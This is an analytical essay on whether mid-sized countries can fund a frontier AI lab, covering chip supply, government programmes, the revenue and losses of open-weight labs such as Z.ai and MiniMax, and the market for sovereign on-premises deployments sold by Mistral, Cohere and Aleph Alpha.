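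*Against Comparative Advantage* argues that controlling a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if it can endure American escalation, in the chip trade and elsewhere, and that any middle power would find this hard. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies at all, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

Because the chips would arrive over several years, American officials could also allow the first deliveries, see whether the lab was succeeding, and then stop the rest. By then the coalition would have spent much of its money. Stockpiling chips early would reduce this risk, but the lab would need even more chips from Nvidia at once and would be left with older hardware.

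Building the data centers is a more familiar problem. Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. The gigafactories are taking much longer. The EU announced them in February 2025, and Brookings reports that the first should start operating around mid-2028.

### Researchers, agents and customers

Hiring from American labs would bring in their methods as well as their people. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and considers it essential, because a new lab can't rediscover everything itself. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, claims that countries outside the United States and China have most of the world's top researchers. Those researchers may help less than their numbers suggest, because a new lab needs people who have recently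 worked on frontier models. People hired from American labs may also bring less knowledge than before, because those labs increasingly keep their teams separate, so each employee knows fewer of the secrets.

Meta has had trouble turning researchers and chips into a leading model. The new lab would have the same resources and could run into the same trouble, and it would also have to satisfy a dozen governments.

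The lab would also need AI agents to write its code, and the best ones are American. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones, and that other companies could do the same. This obstacle looks smaller than it did in June. A lab could run the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips until it had something better, if the governments were willing to let a Chinese model write code for a strategic project.

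Leicht expects the lab's first model to come soon after the first data centers open and to be a few months behind the frontier. If things go well, Leicht expects a frontier model about two years after launch, which would stay competitive for about three months. To pay for the next one, the lab would need customers, and American companies already have most of them.

The first customers would probably be governments and operators of sensitive infrastructure. If the lab's yearly compute bill matched Anthropic's current $40 billion, paying it would take nearly 2% of all EU public purchasing. Leicht would also consider protectionist measures to bring in private companies as customers. These measures would do less damage if the model were at the frontier, but they would hurt companies whenever it fell behind.

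The project needs all of these steps to succeed. If the coalition, the company, the chips, the staff and the customers each had a 70% chance of working out, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole project would have about a one in six chance of success. The 70% figure is an illustration, and it may be too high for the chips.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to try. Leicht invites some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to treat it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that the idea fails because of what it would require. Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would happily pay its share, and prefers that countries negotiate access to American models while making themselves hard to replace in the supply chain. But if access to the frontier proves decisive and Washington proves unreliable, Leicht sees no other strategy that offers certainty.

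### What governments have committed

So far, governments have funded much smaller projects, most of which have other aims. A dash means no budget figure is given.

| Programme | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, FRONTia | ¥1 trillion (about $6.3bn) over five years | Models for robots and industry |
| EU, AI gigafactories | €10bn public, plus a hoped-for €20bn private | Up to seven large data centers |
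| Seven European countries, EFAI | Over €1bn at the start | Research on new kinds of AI |
| Germany, Next Frontier AI Challenge | €125m over two years | Three new labs |
| Germany, SOOFI | €20m until July 2026 | An open model with 100bn parameters |
| EU, Frontier AI Grand Challenge | — | One model with over 400bn parameters |
| South Korea, Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | — | Competing Korean models |

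Even with the full €10 billion of public money for the gigafactories, these budgets total about $19 billion, or 4% of Leicht's. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the gigafactory money was committed. Counting only that €1 billion, the total is less than $9 billion.

Japan's programme is the most substantial. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* (2025) reported a plan to spend about ¥300 billion in the first year, and by August the figure had risen to ¥387.3 billion, according to IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026). The money supports Noetra, a company whose 44 investors include Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Its planned 27,500 Nvidia chips are fewer than 1% of the number in Leicht's budget, though they are a newer generation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Noetra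 planned to hire about 100 AI engineers. The company's announcement, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (Honda), describes a team built around engineers on loan from its members and investors. This is cheaper than hiring from OpenAI but brings in none of OpenAI's methods.

The South Korean government supports several groups of companies that compete to develop models. Brookings cites a count by the country's science ministry, which found that Epoch AI's list of notable releases in 2025 included 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Eight is impressive for a country of its size, but a model can be notable without being near the frontier.

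The newest programme is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Finland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg launched with the European Commission on December 2, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)), and work should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, puts the lab's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that figure is right, the lab will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running around the clock.

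The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge sounds closer to what Leicht wants, since it will give one winner access to public supercomputers to train a frontier model. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) states the goal as a model of over 400 billion parameters that can outperform the world's best. DeepSeek's R1 already had 671 billion parameters a year before the competition opened, so the EU could meet the size requirement and still be far from the frontier.

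More money may be coming. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, reported that the EU is considering a fund to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, described a plan by 19 EU countries to direct more than €10 billion to industrial AI. Even if both plans went ahead and all the money went to a single frontier lab, though neither is meant for that, the total would be less than a fifth of Leicht's budget. Some of the headline sums also overlap. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* argues that the EU often announces money it has already committed, and notes that the €1 billion the EU celebrated in April resembles a yearly target from 2018.

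Published proposals for joint development range from modest to very ambitious:

- *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that countries share computing power, specialized data and early training runs, then concentrate on research that doesn't require matching the leaders' scale. It has no headline budget comparable with Leicht's.
- The think tank CFG wants a European nonprofit lab with a budget in the billions, citing an Epoch AI estimate that only organizations with that kind of money will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI's initial funding barely reaches that level even before spreading it over several years.
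- Brookings estimates several hundred billion dollars for a joint effort focused on robots and industry, and concedes that existing European and national sources can plausibly provide only tens of billions.
- A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reported. All countries other than the United States and China currently share about 10%.

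### Betting on a different method

A lab that can't afford to copy the frontier labs might look for a method that needs less compute. EFAI intends to study new designs, including "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings change. AMI Labs, founded in Paris by the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, also works on world models. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Its main purpose is safety, but Leicht includes it among the attempts at a new approach.

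Germany is spreading its money over several ideas. SPRIND (2026), the country's agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams in July. One wants to train a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text or images, and others are trying to automate scientific discovery. A team that reaches the final stage can receive up to €26.5 million in all, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. SPRIND hopes each winner will then raise about €1 billion from outside investors.

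Leicht calls such projects long shots. A better method may not exist, or it may not work for the most important tasks. If it does exist, a lab with more researchers and far more compute has a better chance of finding it. One percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $500 million, nearly three times what EFAI's private partners have promised per year. OpenAI could therefore outspend EFAI on unusual ideas without noticeably slowing its main work.

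Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, replies that a lab that copies what the leaders did five years ago will end up "exactly there: five years behind" (SPRIND). This is a good argument against copying slowly, though Chinese labs have shown that a follower can be months behind instead of years. CFG replies more convincingly that a nonprofit can pursue risky research that companies under profit pressure would avoid. A company that earns billions from language models has good reason to use its next chip for them. Rich companies can also fail to make the most of their own discoveries. Google researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI, then much smaller, used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot.

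A small lab that made the discovery would still have to keep its lead. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and there is no reason to think OpenAI would take longer to copy DeepSeek. EFAI plans to do open research, which would make copying even easier.

Once rivals had copied the method, their extra compute would give them an advantage again. The small lab could keep up only if more compute stopped improving models at a scale it could afford, which hasn't happened with language models so far.

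Exclusive data could also protect a lead. Brookings argues that Japanese manufacturers' data on machines and production would be hard for others to reproduce, and that companies could train a shared model without letting the raw data leave their factories. Such data seems a more promising basis for a specialized lab than hoping to beat OpenAI with better ideas and fewer chips. But China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan, so Chinese companies may have even more data of this kind.

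Even a low chance of a major discovery could still justify the small bets, since SPRIND's whole competition costs about 0.03% of Leicht's budget. But a government shouldn't count on such a discovery to secure its access to frontier AI.

### Can a country build an advantage it lacks?

POSCO, the Korean steelmaker that succeeded against the World Bank's advice, is the obvious test case. A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce by giving up less of other goods than other countries would. The World Bank thought South Korea's advantage was in machinery, and its assessment led the US Export-Import Bank to refuse POSCO a loan. By 1985, POSCO's production costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel and two thirds below those of US Steel, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. A year later, POSCO agreed to help modernize one of US Steel's plants.

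The World Bank acknowledged in 1991 that South Korea had achieved "dynamic comparative advantage", an advantage that a country creates through investment and experience. Not every such advantage is worth trying to build, and a frontier lab would face several problems that the steelmaker POSCO didn't.

POSCO could buy a mature technology and then improve on it. Japanese steelmakers supplied much of the expertise, and money from Japan's 1965 settlement with South Korea helped pay for the mill. A frontier lab would need similar help from American companies and the US government, which have strong reasons to refuse. POSCO could also import its iron ore from several countries, whereas the new lab would depend on one American company for most of its chips.

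A steelmaker can also survive while it learns. Steel is expensive to ship, so a mill that isn't the world's best can still sell to nearby builders and shipyards, especially with some government protection. AI reaches customers anywhere almost instantly, so distance doesn't protect a lab with a weaker model. POSCO had about twelve years to win over the World Bank, far longer than a lab could take when its American rivals are growing so fast.

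The analogy fits Noetra better than it fits Leicht's project. Japan already has the factories, the engineers, and customers with a reason to buy locally. Experience with machines in real workplaces could become a lasting advantage. But Brookings reports that Noetra doesn't aim to have its model for robots until around fiscal year 2030, and Chinese robot makers will be gaining experience in the meantime.

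## How open-weight models earn money

No government has offered a lab close to Leicht's $500 billion, so most labs outside the United States that want to build general models will have to trail the frontier. Many of them publish their weights, which makes it harder to earn money because anyone with enough chips can run the models and charge for them without having paid for the research.

### Hosting a model that anyone can host

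The simplest way for a lab to earn money is to run the model and charge for each token through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The lab then competes with every cloud company that has downloaded the same weights.

Z.ai's gross margin on API sales was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so Z.ai charged about $1.33 for every dollar of those costs. A rival with the same serving costs could undercut Z.ai by charging $1.10 and still make a profit, because it has no research to fund.

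The lab's main protection is to serve the model more cheaply than others can. At each step, a chip reads weights from memory whether it is serving one user or fifty, so a host with more simultaneous users pays less for each one. The lab can also start writing software for its model before anyone else has seen the model. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of the year. The company now serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, using software it wrote for those chips.

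A rival with better chips could still match those costs. The lab also needs enough chips to meet demand. *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* (Li, 2026) reports that a shortage of computing power held back Z.ai's growth earlier this year. When an open lab runs out of capacity, its customers can buy the same model from another provider, while a closed lab's customers have to wait or switch to a different model.

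The largest customers have the most to gain from leaving Z.ai's API. A company that spends $50 million a year on it pays about $12 million above direct costs, which might be enough to justify renting chips and running the weights itself. Z.ai also seems to depend increasingly on these customers. Huxiu reports that daily use by Z.ai's ten largest customers grew 98-fold between January and August, while total token use grew about 40-fold.

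Labs try to keep customers by selling more than tokens. Z.ai has a subscription for programmers, and MiniMax sells its own coding tool. MiniMax's managers argue that open weights get a model into other companies' software faster, while long-run pricing power depends on quality, cost, reliability, the pace of new releases and service to companies (Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元* (2026)). Because rivals can't copy a model until it is released, a lab has an advantage for as long as it can afford to keep making better ones.

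### Other things to sell

A licence can stop rivals from hosting the weights commercially. Mistral published Mistral Large 2 in 2024 under terms that allowed research but required companies to pay for commercial use. Such a licence works well against a large cloud company, which would be easy to catch and sue, but less well against a firm that quietly runs the model on its own servers. The bigger problem is that customers can choose a model with looser terms, such as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone may host and sell.

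Keeping the strongest model closed gives much better protection, since rivals have no weights to host. The lab can publish smaller or older models to attract developers and charge for the best one. But customers who want to run the best model on their own machines need a private contract, and developers may prefer a competitor that publishes everything. Mistral kept Medium 3 closed in 2025 but published the weights of Medium 3.5 a year later.

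A lab can also adapt a model to a client's data and install it on the client's servers. Any capable consultancy can do this with open weights, but the lab knows how it trained the model and may have earlier versions that are easier to adapt. The work is hard to expand because each new client needs more engineers. Z.ai used to depend on this business, which brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, or nearly three quarters of its revenue, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

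That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, mostly because API sales grew fast, but revenue from installations also fell by a fifth, and their gross margin dropped from 59.1% to 37.9%. Z.ai says it cut back on selling licences because better models let it charge for continuous use instead. Free weights may also have hurt the business, since a client can download GLM and pay a cheaper firm to install it.

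Finally, a lab can rent out chips. The weights offer no protection in this business, because the lab competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on price and reliability. A popular open model might bring customers to the lab's data center, but they could run the same model elsewhere.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai earn

The published accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are the best evidence on whether any of this can pay for research. The figures below come from Z.ai's announcement and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Auditors have checked the 2025 figures but not these half-year ones. Z.ai reports in yuan, so its figures are converted at the company's own rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

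| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $117m | $142m |
| API and related business services | $74m | $123m |
| Consumer apps | $43m | — |
| Installed models and agents, other services | — | $19m |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 283% | 400% |
| Gross margin | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Gross profit | $21m | $37m |
| Research spending | $297m | $317m |
| Adjusted loss | $293m | $292m |

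The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial liabilities. Those changes make the official figures misleading. MiniMax's official loss shrank by 11% over the year, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* points out that the fall in the official loss came almost entirely from an accounting effect of the listing.

Both labs are losing less relative to their sales. Z.ai lost 9.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 2.1 yuan a year later. MiniMax's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $4.56 to $2.51. But higher sales don't yet cover the growth in research spending. Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while its research spending rose by about 540 million.

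Revenue per dollar of research compute shows more directly whether customers are paying for the next model. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, it was about $0.15 for Z.ai, $0.37 for MiniMax and $1.10 for Anthropic.

The table's 2026 research spending includes salaries as well as compute, so the compute has to be estimated. Compute was about four fifths of Z.ai's research spending in the first half of 2025. If that share still holds, Z.ai now earns about $0.55 per dollar of research compute, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. MiniMax's entire wage bill for the half-year was $69 million, so its research compute was probably between $228 million and $297 million. That gives $0.39 to $0.51 of revenue per dollar of research compute.

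Subtracting the cost of serving customers widens the gap with Anthropic. Anthropic made about $0.44 of gross profit per dollar of research compute in 2025. By the same estimates, Z.ai made about $0.14 in the first half of 2026 and MiniMax less than $0.10.

Sales have grown quickly since June. Z.ai told investors that its August API revenue, multiplied by 12, came to $1.6 billion. That is about $133 million for the month, almost as much as it took in during the previous half-year. Li reported that Z.ai has since raised its target for the end of the year to $3 billion. MiniMax reported more than $800 million in annualized revenue for August, but TMTPost mentions a suspicion that the company multiplied one week's revenue by 52, in which case one good week could have inflated the figure.

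A simple calculation shows how much revenue each lab needs:

revenue needed = research spending ÷ gross margin

At the first half's pace, Z.ai spends $634 million a year on research. Its margin is 24.6%, so it needs about $2.6 billion of revenue to cover that spending. Revenue of $3 billion would be enough, not counting sales and office costs. If research spending grew by another third, as it did over the past year, Z.ai would need $3.4 billion. MiniMax spends $594 million a year on research and has a margin of 17.9%, so it needs about $3.3 billion, roughly four times its August revenue rate.

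For now, shareholders pay the difference. By the end of June, Z.ai had spent more than 93% of the money it raised in its January listing. In July, it raised another HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling shares at HK$1,588 each (李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). The listing price had been HK$116.2. Z.ai raised more in July than Mistral did in September, and it sold only about 4% of the company, while Mistral sold a seventh.

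MiniMax raised about $2 billion that month by selling shares and convertible bonds (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). That is 17 times its revenue for the half-year.

### Who can raise prices

Z.ai and MiniMax both tried charging more in 2026, with opposite results. Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between January and August, while use of its models kept growing. Huxiu cautions that the higher average doesn't mean Z.ai doubled its list prices, and part of the increase may come from customers choosing more expensive models. Z.ai did raise the price of its coding subscription.

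MiniMax released its M3 model on June 1 at twice the API price of the previous version. The company's shares fell almost 16% that day. About a week later, MiniMax permanently halved the price, returning it to the old level. TMTPost notes that M3 scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, well below Kimi K3's 57. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored 60.

The difference in quality is the most likely explanation. Customers could easily replace MiniMax's model, but a lab can charge more when its model does work that cheaper ones can't. This ability is especially valuable in coding, where one task can take many rounds of reading files, running code and fixing mistakes. A model that fails less often saves the customer time as well as tokens.

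Discounts may also explain why MiniMax's gross margin fell from 25.4% in 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. A larger share of its sales came from businesses, which had historically brought higher margins than its consumer apps, so the overall margin should have risen. TMTPost concludes that MiniMax won the extra sales by charging low prices. MiniMax's managers expect the margin to improve in the second half, partly because the next version of M3 should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch.

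MiniMax has done better with video. It published the weights of its H3 model this summer, and people downloaded them more than 24 million times in about three weeks. Use of MiniMax's own paid H3 service also grew quickly, according to Caijing. This suggests that free weights can bring in paying customers. But MiniMax charges only about a third as much as makers of comparable video models, so the low price may have attracted many of those customers.

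### Mistral's data centers

Mistral, Europe's leading lab, had annualized revenue of over $400 million in February, about four times what the Chinese lab Z.ai earned in all of 2025. In August, Z.ai's annualized revenue was four times Mistral's February figure. Mistral has probably grown since February too, but it is no longer clear that it earns more than Z.ai, which gives away stronger models.

Mistral is increasingly trying to earn money from infrastructure. Alongside its models and software, it now sells cloud computing for training and running models, and promises that customers won't depend on a single vendor's plans, prices or availability. That promise also makes it easier for customers to leave Mistral's models, because they can rent its chips to run other developers' open-weight models, such as Kimi or GLM. Mistral would still earn the rent, so its infrastructure business could do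 well even if customers stopped wanting its models.

People disagree about whether this business supports Mistral's research or is replacing it. The article on Developpez.com described a retreat from direct competition with OpenAI, while Mistral presents its research as the foundation of everything else it sells. Mensch said the September money would go toward training "bigger and faster models" (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

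The rent alone is unlikely to pay for much research. Suppose a lab builds a $1 billion data center that lasts five years. Wear and aging cost $200 million a year, interest at 8.5% costs $85 million in the first year, and power and staff cost $50 million a year. If customers pay $400 million a year in rent, the lab has $65 million left in the first year. It would need almost ten such data centers, costing nearly $10 billion, to pay for research on Z.ai's scale.

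These numbers are assumptions, and a shortage of chips could push rents much higher. Owning a data center also has advantages that don't appear in the profit. The lab can train its own models there without paying another company's margin, and it can use chips that customers don't want. But when demand is strong, every chip it uses for training is one it could have rented to a customer. Mistral doesn't publish accounts that separate research from infrastructure, so the quality of its next models will be the best evidence of where the money went.

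### Why Meta and Alibaba have pulled back

Meta was once the best-known supporter of open weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that they protect privacy, let outsiders check models for safety problems and let other developers improve Meta's work. He also said that Meta didn't make its money selling access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue.

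By April 2026, Meta was moving away from this policy. Epoch AI described reports that Meta had discussed replacing Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest planned open model, with a closed one, and would keep its next-generation model closed. Meta then said it planned to eventually offer open versions of its new models. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company behind Qwen, also showed signs of keeping more of its models closed.

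The companies' exact reasons are uncertain, but the economics have changed. A lab gives up more revenue by giving away a model when it has enough computing capacity to sell access itself. Open weights also let competitors study the model's design and train on its outputs without limits.

Publishing the weights later avoids part of this cost. Because a given capability gets cheaper quickly, a company can charge for a model while it is new and give it away once most of its commercial value is gone. Outside developers still get a free model, but by then it is no longer close to the best.

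Alibaba's position is different because it rents out computing power. A free Qwen model can bring developers to its cloud, but they can also run Qwen on Amazon's. A closed model keeps them on Alibaba's servers. Alibaba also profits from other labs' models. TMTPost reported that in 2026 MiniMax raised the limit on its planned three-year purchases of Alibaba's cloud services from $375 million to $1.2 billion. Alibaba can therefore benefit from the growth of open models without publishing its best ones.

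Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights after DeepSeek published R1. A company whose closed model isn't selling well gives up little revenue by releasing the weights and might attract some developers.

### What free Chinese models do to everyone else's prices

A European, Indian or Korean lab has to compete with what a customer would pay to run a Chinese model instead. Suppose a data center in Frankfurt can run GLM at a profit for $1 per million tokens. A European lab with an equally good model can't charge much more than $1, even if it needs $2 to pay for its research. If its model is worse, it may have to charge less than $1.

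The lab can't charge extra for keeping data in Europe, because the Chinese model GLM can run in Frankfurt and keep the data there too. It can charge extra only for things GLM lacks, such as a developer the customer trusts, a contract under local law, better support or greater skill in the local language. Some banks and ministries will pay a lot for these, but a small software company probably won't.

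The price that labs have to beat keeps falling. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, costs one tenth as much as GLM-5.2, which was two months old, and Z.ai reports that it performs better. Chinese labs are also selling directly in other countries. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, though that figure includes revenue from its consumer apps. Even MiniMax couldn't sustain a price increase against other Chinese models, and labs elsewhere face the same competition, often with weaker models.

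These prices may be too low to last. Z.ai and MiniMax both charge more than the direct cost of their services, but neither earns enough to cover its research, so their shareholders are partly subsidizing the low prices. Prices could rise if investors stopped subsidizing them, but weights already downloaded would remain available. A European lab would get some relief from this competition only as those models became outdated.

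Free models also save other labs money. A Korean or Indian lab can adapt GLM instead of pre-training its own model, and spend what it saves on local data and customer service. It would then depend on Chinese labs for its next big improvement, unless it found another open model to build on.

### When open weights pay for the next model

Whether open weights can support a lab depends on how much of the spending on its model reaches the lab:

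money for research = total spending on the model × the lab's share × gross margin

Suppose customers spend $3 billion a year on a lab's model across all hosts. If the lab keeps 80% of those sales, or $2.4 billion, at a 25% margin, it has $600 million for research, about what Z.ai and MiniMax each spend. If rival hosts take half of that $2.4 billion, the lab has $300 million for research. It would also have to match the rivals' prices, and if that cut its margin to 10%, it would have only $120 million.

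A lab can therefore fund its next open model with revenue from the current one only if that model is among the best available, so that customers will pay more than the cost of running it, and the lab remains one of the model's cheapest and most reliable hosts. The lab also has to keep its research spending far below a frontier lab's by learning from the leaders. Z.ai comes closest to meeting these conditions, but to break even, it still needs revenue to almost double from the August level by the end of the year while research costs stay under control.

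For other companies, open weights are mainly a way to sell something else. Amazon can publish Ergo and earn money from the cloud customers who run it, even if the model itself never makes a profit. DeepSeek has had its founder's hedge fund to pay for research, so it hasn't needed to recover the cost from users. A company that rents out chips gains from any popular open model, whether or not it made the model. It therefore has a reason to want such models to exist, but less reason to pay for developing one.

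Mistral is somewhere in between. If it earned the same margin as Z.ai's API, it would need about $2.6 billion a year in revenue from its models to fund research on Z.ai's scale. That is more than six times the total revenue it reported in February. It could fund that research with less revenue if customers paid a large premium for control.

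## Selling control to companies and governments

Banks, ministries and armies will pay more for a model if they also get control over it. That premium matters most to labs whose models trail the free Chinese ones, and both Mistral and Cohere rely on it.

### What the customer buys

A customer that pastes a contract into an ordinary chatbot sends the text to the supplier's servers. If the model runs on the customer's own servers, the text stays in-house. Keeping data in the country is a weaker guarantee. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) calls this data localization and points out that a foreign company may still have access to the data. It reserves the term data sovereignty for control that extends to the machines and software that process the data.

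Some customers also want a model they can change and keep. With a copy of the weights, they can train the model further on their own documents and decide when to replace it. If they use a model through an API, the supplier can retire it, and a bank that has spent six months testing it for loan decisions would have to start again.

Private computing gives a customer chips that serve nobody else. The customer knows what the chips will cost, and the supplier can't ration them when other customers need more.

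The remaining benefit is freedom from a foreign shut-off, which became much easier to sell after Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June. A model running on the customer's own machines would have kept working. Mistral also promises that customers can audit the systems they build around its models, so a ministry could, for example, trace an answer to its source documents.

Not every customer wants full control. Cohere installs its models either on the client's premises or in an isolated part of a public cloud. In an isolated part of Amazon's cloud, other companies can't see the client's data, but the US government still has power over Amazon.

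Many of Cohere's customers probably aren't looking for independence from the United States. *Cohere at $150M ARR*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that the American share of Cohere's revenue fell from about 85% to 55% in less than a year. An American bank has little reason to fear an American export ban, so Cohere's American customers must mainly be paying for privacy and customization. The market for control is therefore larger than the market for independence from the United States, but American suppliers can compete for much of it.

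### A deployment on the client's own machines

In July 2024, Aleph Alpha announced that government employees in its home state of Baden-Württemberg would soon use its software to manage files, search documents and write emails, as Bergen (2024) reported in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*. A project of this kind typically goes through six steps:

1. The client and the lab sign a contract for several years. It sets the fee, how quickly the lab must fix faults, and whether the client can keep using the weights after the contract ends.
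2. The client buys or rents the hardware. A very large model such as Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, while a model with 7 billion parameters can run on one.
3. Engineers install the model and connect it to the client's files. They have to make sure it shows employees only the documents they already have permission to read.
4. The engineers fine-tune the model on the client's documents and test it on the client's work. Aleph Alpha's engineers build custom tests for this, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*.
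5. When the lab releases a better model, the engineers install it and repeat the tuning and testing.
6. The lab provides support for as long as the contract lasts.

Singh and Sengupta warn that updates like those in step 5 can gradually change a model's behavior and make it depend on foreign services again, so the client needs people who can check each one. A client that refuses updates avoids this problem, but its model will fall further behind the frontier every month.

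The client's costs are mostly fixed, so control costs a large bank much less per token than a small one. Suppose a bank buys 64 chips, including servers, for $3.2 million and uses them for four years, which comes to $800,000 a year. Power, space and technicians cost another $700,000 a year, and the lab charges $2 million, for a total of $3.5 million. The bank pays $3.50 per million tokens if it processes a trillion a year, but $35 if it processes only 100 billion. Its chips will probably stand idle most nights, whereas a company that hosts models for thousands of customers can keep its chips busy.

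For the lab, the main cost is engineers. The numbers below are assumptions, with each engineer costing $250,000 a year.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2m | $2m |
| Engineers | 6 | 2 |
| Cost of engineers | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Gross margin | 25% | 75% |

Over a four-year contract, the lab takes in $8 million and spends $3 million, for a gross margin of 62.5%. If updates required two more engineers in each later year, the margin would fall below 45%. Growth is the harder problem, because the lab would need 600 engineers to take on 100 new clients in a year, while a software company can sell 100 more copies of its program with almost no extra work.

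### Service margins or software margins

The evidence from companies is mixed. Cohere told investors that its gross margin averaged 70% in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*, which cites a memo that CNBC obtained. Sacra estimates the margin at 70% to 80%, which is typical of software. It attributes this to Cohere getting about 85% of its revenue from private deployments, where clients pay for the hardware.

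Aleph Alpha looks much more like a consultancy. Its accounts for 2025, Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €31.0m | €41.5m |
| Services bought from other companies | €9.8m | €16.0m |
| Staff | €13.0m | €32.0m |
| Other operating costs | €18.7m | €26.9m |
| Loss for the year | €2.1m | €34.1m |

Aleph Alpha's revenue rose by €10.5 million, while its spending on staff and bought-in services rose by €25.1 million. Some of the new employees may have been researchers, or people the company hired ahead of future contracts. But at the end of the year, it owned only €8.3 million of equipment, software and other fixed assets, clearly too little for a business built on its own computing power.

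These accounts list costs by type and don't give a gross margin. If half the staff costs were for client work, the margin would be 23%. Z.ai's margin on installations was 37.9% in the first half of 2026, also far below Cohere's. Accounting could explain part of the difference, because a company can raise its reported gross margin by counting engineers who work with clients as sales or research staff. Cohere's product may also be more standardized.

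A lab that sells control seems to have a service company's costs while it is adding clients. Its margins can approach a software company's if those clients stay for years and ask for little new work. Labs need fast growth to pay for research, so they will spend most of their time adding clients, with a service company's costs.

### How much demand there is

BetaKit reports that Cohere reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, above its target of $200 million, and told investors in February 2026. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of contracts in force at one moment, so a fast-growing company books much less than that over the preceding year. Cohere reported growth of more than 50% a quarter throughout 2025. At exactly 50%, it would have booked about $120 million that year.

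Cohere's recurring revenue is now probably around $400 million. Sacra estimated it at $150 million for October 2025, and Cohere has reported growth of more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. If both figures are right, recurring revenue has grown by about 19% a quarter since the end of 2025, which is fast for most companies but much slower than Cohere's growth the year before.

Dina reported that Cohere's customer count grew 20-fold in a year, to 300. That implies 15 customers a year earlier, who would have paid an average of $10 million each, compared with about $1.3 million now. Either the new customers are much smaller, perhaps because many are still running trials, or Cohere has changed how it counts them.

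Mistral says it works with more than 125 global enterprises, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. This count seems to leave out smaller customers, so it isn't comparable with Cohere's count of 300. Mistral's total revenue, which was running at over $400 million a year in February, also includes products that have little to do with control.

Some of these customers are also owners. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round, and the investment arm of Bell Canada, a Cohere customer, joined Cohere's latest round. An investor may buy from a lab partly to help it succeed, so its orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a customer with no stake in the lab.

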